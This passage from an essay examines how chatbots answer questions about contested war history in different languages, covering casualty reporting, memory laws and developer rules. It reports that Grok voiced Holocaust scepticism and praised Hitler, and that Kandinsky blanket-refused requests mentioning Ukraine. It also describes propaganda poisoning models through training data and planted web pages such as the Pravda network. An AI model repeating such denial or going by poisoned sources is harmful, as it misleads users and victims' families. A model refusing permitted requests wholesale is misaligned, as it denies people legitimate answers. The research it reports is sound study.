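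The Chinese reports also object to Gennai, an AI platform that the Japanese government is testing with about 180,000 of its employees. China Military Online's *Japan's dangerous attempt to use AI to whitewash crimes of aggression* (2026) says that Gennai's search database contains cabinet decisions, parliamentary records and official gazettes from May 1947 onwards, when the present constitution took effect. It objects that the core sources don't include wartime archives or the records of the Tokyo trial. This is a fair concern about a tool that helps to draft ministers' answers to parliament. But Japan's 1995 apology for its "colonial rule and aggression" was a cabinet decision, so the database should contain it. The court delivered the Tokyo judgment in November 1948, so the starting date can't be what excludes it, contrary to what People's Daily suggests. Gennai is also a platform for civil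 servants, so its sources don't explain what ChatGPT tells the public.

People's Daily also alleges that right-wing groups deliberately feed distorted history to AI models. None of these reports quotes a reply from the Japanese government, and no one seems to have independently tested the claim about Japanese prompts. That claim is therefore a single-party claim, the lowest grade on the confidence scale.

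Japanese and Chinese answers probably still differ somewhat, given what the studies of other languages have found. To test this properly, researchers would need to publish their questions, ask each one many times in several languages, and have historians from more than one country check the answers. They could build on the design of *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), which includes models for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English and questions in all four languages. Under the symmetry test, they would also have to ask in Chinese about China's own wars, such as its 1979 offensive in Vietnam.

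### Respect or flattery

Not everyone would want to remove these differences. Guey and colleagues accept that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian well. According to a Japanese newspaper report cited by 龚 (2026), Japan's Digital Agency has brought Japanese-made models into Gennai because it wants government AI to respect "Japanese culture and values". *历史不容篡改！日本给AI“投毒”大错特错*, 龚's commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, treats this as proof of a political agenda. But respecting a culture can be as innocent as using the right form of address for a widow or knowing what people do at a grave.

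There is also a serious argument for answering from local memory. Someone who asks in Korean about a war often wants to understand what their grandparents lived through, and an answer based on American accounts may not help. English-language accounts already reach readers everywhere. If models gave everyone the same version, people in small nations might get another country's account of their own history.

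A person's language is a poor guide to their community. Many Ukrainians speak Russian at home, including soldiers who are fighting Russia. A model that inferred their view of the war from their language would give them Moscow's account. French speakers include people whose grandparents fought on opposite sides in Algeria. Even when the model guesses correctly, the reader can't tell from the answer that it would have been different in another language.

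One way to tell respect from flattery is to imagine two readers exchanging their answers. If an Italian finds more about Popov in the Russian answer about radio than in her own, she has learned something and has little reason to feel deceived. If an Israeli and a Palestinian are given death tolls for the same airstrike that differ by a third, at least one number is false. A true answer can also flatter. An Arvenian given two paragraphs about Captain Ilvar's courage at Lesk and one clause about the 400 civilians would be embarrassed to show that answer to a Tolmari.

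### Testing the rule of constant facts

The main facts have to be equally hard to miss in every language: who did what to whom, how many people suffered, and any fact that an informed reader on the other side would notice first if it were missing. Keeping the facts the same while letting emphasis and examples vary is not enough, because emphasis can hide a fact that is technically present, as in the Lesk answer.

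The rule would be too strict if it required every answer to contain the same facts, because readers already know different things. For example, the joint German-Polish textbook has a Polish supplement, which doesn't make the two editions inconsistent.

A model also has to express the same certainty in every language. If it writes "the massacre" in Chinese and "what China calls a massacre" in Japanese, it has changed a claim of fact, even if the dates and numbers match. The same goes for plain moral judgements, such as that the killings were wrong.

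Word choice is harder, because a literal translation can change the meaning. In Palestinian usage, *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", commonly includes civilians killed in an airstrike, but an English reader may take "martyr" to mean someone who chose to die for a cause. A model should keep the meaning the same in both languages, and here it can do that by writing "civilians killed in the strike".

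The table applies the rule to answers about Nanjing.

| Part of the answer | May it vary? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The event and who was responsible | No | Japanese troops massacred prisoners and civilians after taking the city. |
| The death toll | No | Both answers give the same range, and say whose figures they are. |
| Names of events | Yes, if both are recognisable | A Chinese answer can say "July 7 Incident" and an English one "Marco Polo Bridge Incident". |
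| Background | Yes | A Japanese answer can explain why 13 December is a day of mourning in China. |
| Examples | Yes, if they don't shift the blame | One answer can quote a survivor and another a Japanese soldier's diary. |
| Length and prominence | Only slightly | "Fall of Nanjing" can't be the main subject in one language and the massacre in the other. |

The most serious objection to keeping facts the same across languages is that they may end up being only the facts available in English. A developer could make a model consistent by having it write every answer in English and then translate it. The model would pass a consistency test but omit whatever historians have published only in Korean or Ukrainian. In the study of inventors, this method would have made Popov appear less often in Russian answers instead of more often in English ones.

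Consistency is worth having only if the shared account draws on sources in all the languages concerned. A model with a search tool could search in the languages of both communities and compare the results before answering. If the two sets of sources give different death tolls, every reader should see both figures and the reason for the difference. This takes longer and costs more than a single search, and the model still has to judge which sources are reliable, since a ministry on each side may have published most of the pages.

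For the two pupils in Tallinn with homework on the same statue, the shared part of the answer could read like this:

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia in 1940, and Germany occupied it in 1941. The Red Army took Tallinn from the Germans in September 1944, and Soviet rule lasted until 1991. Many Russians see the soldier as a monument to the victory over Nazi Germany and to relatives who died for it. Many Estonians connect him with the return of the Soviet occupation.

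The answer in Estonian might also explain why Russian-speaking families bring flowers on 9 May. The answer in Russian might add that Soviet authorities deported about 20,000 people from Estonia in March 1949, which many Estonian families still remember. Each addition would tell a pupil something that a classmate may have learned at home. But the pupil who writes in Russian may have an Estonian grandmother who was deported, so the model should give both additions to both pupils if there is room.

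## Writing while the war is still being fought

Historians can compare Estonian and Russian accounts of 1944 because the fighting ended long ago and many archives have opened. While a war continues, a writer depends largely on what the two armies announce, and armies tend to hide their own losses and exaggerate the enemy's. Governments name heroes within days, before anyone can check what those people did. Readers may include soldiers at the front and parents who don't know whether their son is alive, so a false sentence can do harm long before anyone corrects it.

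### Counting dead soldiers

Russia's defence ministry last announced a total for its dead, 5,937, in September 2022, so journalists have had to keep their own count. *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (Mediazona, 2026) explains how Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, keeps a list of names with the BBC's Russian service and a team of volunteers. They take the names from relatives' social media posts, local news and statements by regional officials. The list gives a minimum, because many deaths never become public.

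*The BBC has named 285,023 dead Russian soldiers* (Zoria, 2026) compared the BBC's list in early November 2026 with a state registry that, according to hackers, may contain up to 450,100 war dead. Two weeks later, Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) used data that hackers had taken from Russia's statistics agency. It reported at least 490,000 registered deaths by the end of September and estimated about 700,000 deaths including the missing.

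These numbers are compatible because the BBC's figure counts published names, the registered deaths come from official records, and the estimate of 700,000 also includes people who are probably dead. "Russia has lost 285,000 soldiers" is therefore misleading, even though the number comes from careful work. A fair sentence would be "By November 2026 journalists had confirmed the names of 285,000 Russian soldiers killed, and Mediazona estimated the real total at about 700,000."

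Ukraine's casualty figures need the same care. In February 2026 President Zelensky said that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died and that many more were missing. A writer should attribute that figure to him, because a government at war has reasons to give a low number, and an independent list already had more than 55,000 names.

If a woman asks a chatbot whether her missing husband is dead, it can't answer her from an estimate for all missing soldiers. It should say that it doesn't know and explain how to reach the Red Cross service that traces missing people.

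### The Ghost of Kyiv and Snake Island

In the first days of the full-scale invasion, Ukrainians shared stories of a fighter pilot shooting down one Russian aircraft after another over Kyiv. The table shows what a careful writer could have said about him on each date in 2022.

| Date | What people knew | What a writer could honestly say |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | Social media users credit one pilot with six victories. The defence ministry hints that he may exist. A popular clip of him comes from a video game. | "People in Kyiv are sharing stories about a pilot they call the Ghost of Kyiv. Nobody has named him or confirmed his victories." |
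| 27 February | Ukraine's security service credits him with ten aircraft. | "Ukraine's security service says he has shot down ten aircraft. It has not given a name or evidence." |
| 29 April | Newspapers identify him as Major Stepan Tarabalka, who died in combat on 13 March, and credit him with 40 aircraft. | "Newspapers have named Tarabalka as the Ghost. The air force has not confirmed this." |
| 30 April | The air force says that the Ghost is a legend created by Ukrainians, that he stands for all the pilots who defended Kyiv, and that Tarabalka did not shoot down 40 aircraft. | "The Ghost of Kyiv was a legend. Stepan Tarabalka was a real pilot who died in combat." |

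The wording for 25 February is still accurate as a report of that day. The newspapers later gave Tarabalka, a real man who had died, an invented record, and his family then had to hear the air force deny it. A memorial text for him should describe what he did and leave out the claim about forty aircraft.

The Ukrainian air force corrected the Ghost of Kyiv legend during the war and asked people to check their sources, though some would say that a country fighting for survival needs its legends and that correcting them helps the enemy. A model can explain why the legend comforted people without presenting the pilot as real. Wartime secrecy may justify leaving out a unit's position, but it doesn't require inventing a victory.

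The story of Snake Island, a Ukrainian outpost in the Black Sea, began on the same day.

| Date | What people knew | What a writer could honestly say |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 February | A recording has a defender answering a Russian warship's demand for surrender with an obscenity. Zelensky says the border guards there died, and promises them posthumous awards. Russia says 82 soldiers surrendered. | "Zelensky says the border guards died. Russia says 82 soldiers surrendered. Nobody independent has confirmed either account." |
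| 26 February | Ukraine's border service says the guards may be alive. | "Ukrainian officials now think that the guards they had reported dead may be alive." |
| 28 February | Ukraine's navy says the defenders are alive and in Russian captivity. | "The defenders survived and are prisoners. Earlier Ukrainian reports of their deaths were wrong." |
| Late March | Roman Hrybov, the marine whom Ukraine credits with the reply, returns in a prisoner exchange and receives a medal. | "Hrybov is home. Other members of the garrison are still in captivity." |

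In this case the Russian account was closer to the truth about whether the men had survived, so a writer who rejected every Russian statement as propaganda would have got it wrong. The Ukrainian account may have been an honest mistake, because officials had lost contact with the garrison. A plaque to "the thirteen who died" would have had to come down within days, but a speech honouring the men for refusing the warship's first demand to surrender would have needed little correction.

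### Ambulances in Rafah

On 23 March 2025 Israeli soldiers in Rafah, in the Gaza Strip, fired on ambulances and other emergency vehicles and killed fifteen medics, rescue workers and UN staff. A week later, searchers had recovered the bodies, most of them from a mass grave. The Israeli army said the vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. At that point, a writer could state the deaths as fact but had to attribute the claim about the lights to the army.

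On 4 April The New York Times published a video from the phone of one of the dead medics. It showed clearly marked vehicles with their lights on, and the next day the army acknowledged that its account had been wrong. After that, a writer could state as fact that the vehicles had their lights on. On 20 April the army dismissed a deputy commander and announced that an inquiry had found professional failures. It also said that six of the dead belonged to Hamas but published no proof, so writers still needed to attribute that claim.

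Palestinian authorities have made mistakes of this kind too. After an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, the Hamas-run health ministry blamed an Israeli airstrike and said 500 people had died, and major news organisations repeated the claim in headlines. Human Rights Watch concluded the following month that the evidence pointed to a misfired Palestinian rocket, and questioned the death toll. In both cases, attribution in the headline would have kept readers from mistaking a claim for an established fact.

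### How propaganda reaches a model

Propaganda can influence a model by being repeated in its training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this with Chinese state-coordinated media and found 3.1 million documents matching it in one open collection of training text. They then trained an open model further on such material. After only 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. The experiment shows how repetition can work, but it concerned politics in China and doesn't measure how far Russian war coverage has succeeded in influencing models.

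Propaganda can also enter an AI system's answers through planted pages that turn up in a web search. *AI Manipulation* points out that this works without any change to the model. It works best in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little. Lawfare describes how a false story spreads through fringe sites until a search for its distinctive terms finds mostly copies of it.

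The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and about 40 are in Russian and use the names of Ukrainian regions. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024.

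### Why estimates of its influence differ

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, drew attention to the network with a report by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. Academic researchers then ran their own test, which Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

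Other researchers counted citations instead. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked for Russian state-linked sources in answers in five languages, and FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) covers Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test in which the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group.

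| Test | Date | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Published March 2025 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | Referred to a Pravda site, even to reject its claim | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Published October 2025 | Cited any Russian state-linked source | 18% |
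| FDD | October–November 2025 | Cited Pravda or TASS, a state news agency, for neutral questions on Ukraine | 20% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | Published July 2026 | Treated the fake organisation's claims as legitimate or endorsed them | 16.6% |

The gap between 33 and 5 percent has several possible causes. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters. That can't be the whole explanation, because five of their own thirteen questions came from NewsGuard, and another five followed Pravda stories even more closely. But they tested only four chatbots, some weeks after the NewsGuard report attracted wide attention, so companies may already have fixed some faults.

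They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* separates the two, reporting that 33.5 percent of answers accepted the false claim, 48.2 percent identified it as disinformation, and 18.2 percent were inconclusive. But NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or coding rules, so outsiders can't check how it sorted borderline answers. Even trained people find such cases hard. When Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had coders label search results for *SWARM*, a collection of 2,183 web pages, the coders' typical mistake was to label a page as supporting a Russian narrative when it only mentioned it.

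The lower figure is better documented, but it comes from 416 answers, all in English, on a single day. Both tests used questions about known falsehoods, so neither measures how often ordinary users see one. Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers. FDD reported that 57 percent of answers cited state-aligned propaganda, but it counted Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, which many journalists would not put in the same category as the Pravda network.

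Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, not because Russia has successfully manipulated them. The two explanations overlap, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because someone who invents a secret laboratory also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. In the Demos test, for example, one model cited the fake organisation as evidence that Ukraine processes dead soldiers for meat. More than half of the answers rejected or debunked such claims, but 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI said that its model in the test had since been retired and had never been available in ChatGPT.

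Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-linked sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions and in 24 percent of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

### Filters and their limits

Developers can remove known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language text by topic. They did this because most Russian web text comes from inside Russia, where the law limits what people may publish.

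Tonneau and colleagues found that a list of banned sites missed most of the pages supporting a Russian narrative, because many appeared on mainstream sites. Banning all Russian sources would also exclude good evidence, since the best list of Russian dead depends on local Russian news and relatives' posts. A model has to judge each claim separately. A regional governor's statement that a named soldier has died is strong evidence because it goes against the government's interest, but the same governor's account of why the war began is not.

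Nor can users assume that a model tuned for their country will be accurate about the war. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models built on the same base, using ten disputed claims about the war in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The claims included denials of the killings at Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops murdered hundreds of civilians in March 2022. The model tuned for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when the question was in Russian, while the one tuned for Russian users rejected it most strongly. These were small models without the instructions that commercial services add, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But it does show that training a model to write good Ukrainian doesn't also teach it the facts of the war.

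### Audits of chatbots on the war

The first large audits are now old. For *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh and colleagues asked Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat 28 questions, four times each, in October 2023. Between 27 and 44 percent of the answers, depending on the chatbot, did not fully match what three experts considered accurate. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. But of the answers that mentioned the Kremlin's view, between 7 and 40 percent did not debunk the false claims that came with it, which is false balance.

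The chatbots did badly on the number of Russian dead, with answers from 34,000 to 300,000. The experts' range was 120,000 to 240,000. Mediazona's list of confirmed names stood at roughly 34,000 that month, so the lowest answer may have been a correct count of confirmed deaths, wrongly presented as the total. An answer's accuracy could also change when the researchers repeated the question.

*LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) followed chatbots from the same three companies across languages and over time. Perplexity improved in several languages, but Google's chatbot improved only in English and got worse in languages with less training text. The companies have since replaced all these systems.

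Newer tests are more encouraging, though they still find differences between languages. For *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi asked six chatbots seven questions about the war and found that the language affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda. One of the six was the Russian assistant Alice, which Euronews (2026) reports was caught censoring itself. Seven questions are too few to rank the chatbots. Huo reported that chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda in the August 2026 test. NewsGuard researchers helped write the 30 questions for that test, so the improvement since 2025 is unlikely to be due to a more lenient tester.

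### Pictures of the war

Image models can mislead without stating anything false. For *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked two models in March 2024 for "a professional photo" of 41 Ukrainian cities being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Midjourney, an American model, drew NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities, which have never happened. Kandinsky, a model from the Russian state-controlled bank Sber, blocked every request containing the word "Ukraine" and 49 percent of the rest, including every one that mentioned a Russian attack.

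Both models drew many ruins but few people, so the pictures showed neither victims nor perpetrators. When the researchers asked Midjourney for cities that Russia had destroyed and then occupied, such as Mariupol, it mostly produced attractive, intact streets with Orthodox churches. Such pictures sanitise the war, and viewers notice a missing fact less easily in a picture than in a text. Both models have changed since, but realistic pictures of events that never happened are still a problem. A model asked for a memorial poster can draw a candle or a field and label it as an illustration. It should not produce a "photo" of a real battle, because families may look for their relatives in it.

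### Dates, sources, ranges and corrections

A chatbot usually can't contact the people who read its answer yesterday, so it has to include the uncertainty in the original answer. A few rules follow from the cases above:

1. Date the evidence as well as the event. "As of 26 February, officials think the guards may be alive" remains accurate after the navy's announcement. If a model hasn't searched for recent news, it should say when its information ends.
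2. Name the source and its interest in the answer. "Reports say that 500 people died" hides that one party to the war supplied the number.
3. Say what a figure counts. A range from 285,000 to 700,000 looks like wild disagreement until readers learn that the lower number counts only confirmed names.
4. Raise or lower confidence when evidence arrives, using the scale of confidence above. A side's later admission against its own interest counts for more than another repetition of its first statement.
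5. Correct mistakes openly. "The defenders survived, although Ukraine first reported them dead" helps a reader who remembers the earlier story, whereas silently replacing it leaves that reader confused.

A model asked to write an inscription during a war can suggest waiting or using only confirmed facts, such as a soldier's name and dates.

### Neutrality between an aggressor and its victim

All these rules apply equally to both armies, which some people think is unjust. Archbishop Desmond Tutu is often quoted as saying that if an elephant has its foot on a mouse's tail, the mouse will not appreciate your neutrality. By this argument, a text that gives Moscow's and Kyiv's reasons in matching paragraphs helps the invader, because it makes an attack look like a quarrel. "The conflict that broke out in 2022" has the same fault, since it leaves out who attacked.

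The argument is right about such texts, but a writer can avoid producing them without taking up Ukraine's cause. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 2 March the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. A model can state both facts in every language and add that the invasion broke the UN Charter, which forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. It can report the claim in Russia's wartime textbook that the West forced the war on Russia as the government's justification, without giving it equal weight.

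The legal claim also has limits. The General Assembly is a political body, and no international court has convicted anyone of starting this war. There is strong support for saying that Russia committed aggression, but it would be false to say that Putin has been convicted of it. Many wars never get even a General Assembly vote, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution against itself. If a model used harsh words only where the UN had voted, it would describe countries with powerful allies more mildly. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called that war illegal. Under the symmetry test, a model that writes "invaded" about Russia should use the same word about the United States.

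Some Ukrainians would answer that even-handed fact-checking still hurts the weaker side, which depends on foreign sympathy. That may be true in the short term. But if a writer leaves the Ghost of Kyiv legend unchallenged for Ukraine's sake, readers have less reason to believe that writer about Bucha, where the truth matters far more to Ukraine.

The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), separates the question of whether a war is just from the question of whether soldiers fight it justly. A country can have the right to defend itself and still have soldiers who murder prisoners. UN monitors have documented executions of prisoners by both Russian and Ukrainian forces in this war, many more of them by Russian forces in recent years. Neither the difference in numbers nor the justice of Ukraine's defence excuses a Ukrainian soldier who shot a prisoner.

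The distinction also helps with eulogies. If a Ukrainian widow asks for one that says her husband died defending his country, a model can write it, because Russia had invaded. If a Russian mother asks for a eulogy for her son, who died near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, the model should help her just as warmly. It can write that he was twenty-two, could mend any engine and phoned home every Sunday, if that is what she remembers. She can mourn him without the claim that he died defending Russia from Nazis, and the model should not write it.

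## State laws and company rules on war memory

A company that offers a chatbot in many countries has to deal with memory laws, which prescribe, protect or forbid particular statements about the past. Some punish people who deny an atrocity, and others can punish people who mention one. In 2014 Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic in the Russian city of Perm, reposted an article saying that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in September 1939. The Red Army did invade Poland that month, and an honest chatbot would tell a Russian user much the same thing as the article. A court nevertheless fined Luzgin 200,000 roubles, and Russia's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2016.

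### Laws against denial

German law punishes anyone who publicly approves of, denies or plays down Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. In 2022 parliament extended the law to cover other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but only where the statement could stir up hatred or violence. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 made it a crime to dispute the crimes against humanity defined at the Nuremberg trials.

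French legislators later tried to extend the ban to the Armenian genocide, which they had recognised by law in 2001. The Constitutional Council struck down the extension in 2012, ruling that parliament could not punish people for disputing its own declaration that something was a crime against humanity. That reasoning gives a court's finding more weight than a parliament's, which makes sense because a court hears evidence from both sides before it rules.

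The European Union's Framework Decision of 2008 requires member states to punish public denial of genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when the denial is likely to incite violence or hatred against a group. States may limit the offence to crimes established by a final court ruling. In Bosnia, Serb politicians blocked such a law for years. In July 2021 Valentin Inzko, the international official who oversaw the peace agreement, imposed one shortly before he left office. The law also sets a prison term of at least three years for naming a street after a convicted war criminal or glorifying one. Within days, the parliament of Republika Srpska passed a law refusing to apply it.

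Supporters of laws against denial argue that denial revives the ideology behind the crime and torments survivors. Opponents fear that governments will get used to deciding what is historically true, and that trials give deniers an audience. Deborah Lipstadt, whom David Irving had sued unsuccessfully in London, regretted that an Austrian court jailed him for Holocaust denial in 2006, because she preferred to defeat him with evidence.

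These laws seldom conflict with honest answers, because a model should state a well-established genocide as fact anyway. German law also exempts teaching and research, so a model can quote a denier's argument to explain what is wrong with it. A developer in Bosnia would need more care with memorial texts, because a warm speech about Ratko Mladić could be a crime there even if every sentence in it were accurate.

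### Perinçek v Switzerland

The leading European case concerns Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician who called the Armenian genocide "an international lie" in speeches in Switzerland in 2005. He accepted that Armenians had died in massacres and deportations in the Ottoman Empire from 1915, but denied that this was genocide. A Swiss court convicted him in 2007 under a law against racial discrimination.

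In October 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that Perinçek's conviction had violated his freedom of expression. The court accepted that Switzerland could protect the dignity of Armenians, but found a criminal conviction unnecessary. Perinçek had spoken on a matter of public interest and had not called for hatred. There was no serious tension between Turks and Armenians in Switzerland, and no international treaty obliged the Swiss to punish him. The court said expressly that it was not deciding whether the killings were genocide, so a writer who cites the case as evidence that they weren't is misusing it.

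The court treats the Holocaust differently. It presumes that Holocaust denial incites hatred of Jews, at least in countries that were under Nazi rule, and in 2019 it upheld the German conviction of a far-right politician, Udo Pastörs, for denial in a regional parliament. The dissenting judges in Perinçek's case objected to tying protection to geography. An Armenian in Geneva could fairly ask why the law there protects the memory of her grandparents' deaths less than that of her Jewish neighbour's grandparents. The majority considered the likely effect of a speech in a particular place, not the gravity of the crime. That is a reasonable test for sending someone to prison but a poor one for deciding what a model should write, because the evidence about 1915 is the same in every country.

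In the same year as Perinçek's speeches, Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk with insulting Turkishness after he spoke to a Swiss magazine about the killing of a million Armenians. They later dropped the case. So for a time, a chatbot could have broken one country's law by saying something that the other country's law protected.

### Laws that protect national honour

Luzgin's judges applied article 354.1 of the Russian criminal code, which dates from 2014. Like a denial law, it bans denying facts established at Nuremberg, but it also bans spreading "knowingly false" information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2021 legislators extended it to cover insults to the memory of defenders of the fatherland and to the honour of veterans. This addition is harder for a historian to defend against, because documents can rebut a charge of falsehood, at least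 in an independent court, but not a charge of disrespect.

In 2018 China passed a law protecting heroes and martyrs, and in 2021 it made insulting or slandering them a crime. One of the first people jailed was Qiu Ziming, a blogger who had questioned the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India. He got eight months. The death toll he questioned was a factual claim by one party to the conflict, so a careful writer would have attributed it to the Chinese government.

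In April 2015 Ukraine's parliament gave many organisations, including the OUN and the UPA, the status of fighters for independence. The law declares it unlawful to disrespect them publicly or to deny that their struggle was legitimate, but sets no penalty. About seventy scholars asked the president not to sign it, partly because it seemed to outlaw criticism of the UPA's massacres. Its defenders replied that historians could still study the killings. So far the lack of a penalty has probably protected historians more than the law's wording.

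In early 2018 Poland passed a law that threatened up to three years in prison for anyone who publicly and "contrary to the facts" blamed the Polish nation for Nazi crimes. Much of the anger behind the law was over the phrase "Polish death camps", which is misleading because Germans built and ran the camps. But Israel, the United States and many historians feared that the law would also deter people from discussing Poles who had betrayed or killed Jews. Parliament removed the prison sentences that June but still allowed civil suits. The law also banned denying crimes by "Ukrainian nationalists", until the Constitutional Tribunal struck out that phrase as too vague in January 2019. In 2025 President Nawrocki proposed a ban on promoting Bandera's movement. Ukrainian law protects that movement's fighters from disrespect.

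The table compares the laws from a developer's point of view.

| Law | Longest prison term | Risk that an honest answer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 130 | 5 years | Low |
| France, Gayssot Act | 1 year | Low |
| Bosnia, 2021 amendment | 5 years for denial | Low for answers, higher for tributes to convicted people |
| Russia, article 354.1 | 5 years for statements online | High, for example on 1939 or on crimes by Soviet soldiers |
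| China, heroes and martyrs | 3 years | High, for example on casualties or a hero's conduct |
| Ukraine, 2015 law | None | Some, for criticism of the UPA |
| Poland, 2018 law | None since June 2018 | Low, though someone may sue |

The last column differs because denial laws mostly protect findings, while honour laws protect reputations. An honest writer accepts well-supported findings anyway, but the facts sometimes damage a reputation.

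### Rules aimed at AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and not damage the national image. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out how providers should test their models. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set must include questions about Chinese history and about heroes and martyrs. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid trouble by having its model refuse to discuss national heroes, and the model's answers must stay within the limits of a law under which a doubtful casualty figure can lead to prison.

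The American rules are narrower. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The order cites, as a fault, an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini did make this error in February 2024, when it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people, and Google apologised and paused the feature. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into their purchasing rules by March 2026.

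The order's demand for historical accuracy is reasonable, and developers can satisfy much of its neutrality requirement by disclosing their instructions and tests. But the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration that issued it opposes. An order that warned only against patriotic dogma would be equally one-sided. The actual order covers what companies sell to the government, not what chatbots tell the public, although a company may find it simpler to tune one model for both.

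### Grok and the Holocaust

Most memory laws were written before chatbots, with human speakers in mind. French prosecutors have had to apply one to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, where it answers users publicly.

In May 2025 Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million murdered Jews because numbers can be manipulated for political narratives. That week it also brought up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed those replies on an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, which it then began publishing. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler. The company deleted posts and apologised. A Polish minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. A Turkish court blocked some of its answers for insulting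 President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the republic, whose memory Turkish law protects.

In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. French ministers reported the post, human rights groups filed complaints, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. Investigators searched X's Paris office in February 2026. The suspected offences include denial of crimes against humanity.

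The Gayssot Act was not written for a case like the one French investigators are examining. No employee wrote the sentence about typhus, and none seems to have wanted it. A company can reply that it published a machine's mistake and later corrected it. But xAI chose the training text and the instructions, and it let the answers reach millions of people under its product's name. Gray inferred Irving's intentions from a long series of errors that all favoured Hitler. The errors in xAI's three incidents within one year also lean in one direction, but they are better evidence of careless instructions than of a plan to deny the Holocaust.

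### OpenAI's Model Spec

Governments rarely tell AI developers how to describe war heroes, so developers mostly decide for themselves. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that people can change. Truthfulness and objectivity are firm defaults, which a user or a business building on the model can change only by explicit instruction, so that they don't "quietly drift based on vibes".

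The October 2025 edition separates factual questions from moral ones, much as a careful writer does with claims about Bandera. On factual questions, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to follow evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, the model should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But when a question involves fundamental violations of human rights, such as whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that these are wrong.

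These rules give sensible results in many cases involving war memory. The model would state that the UPA killed tens of thousands of Poles, say yes if asked whether killing the villagers was wrong, and report the arguments about a street name without taking a side. The rules help less with whether Bandera was responsible for the killings, which is only partly a factual question.

OpenAI also warns against avoiding a topic because it is controversial, on the grounds that refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them. One of the bad answers cheerfully describes the square's architecture and its role in national celebrations, which is clearly misleading by omission. The good answer uses the word "massacre" without attribution,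 although OpenAI separately tells the model to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless it is quoting or citing someone. A model that applied this rule strictly would have to write "what critics call a massacre", so the example is a better guide than the rule.

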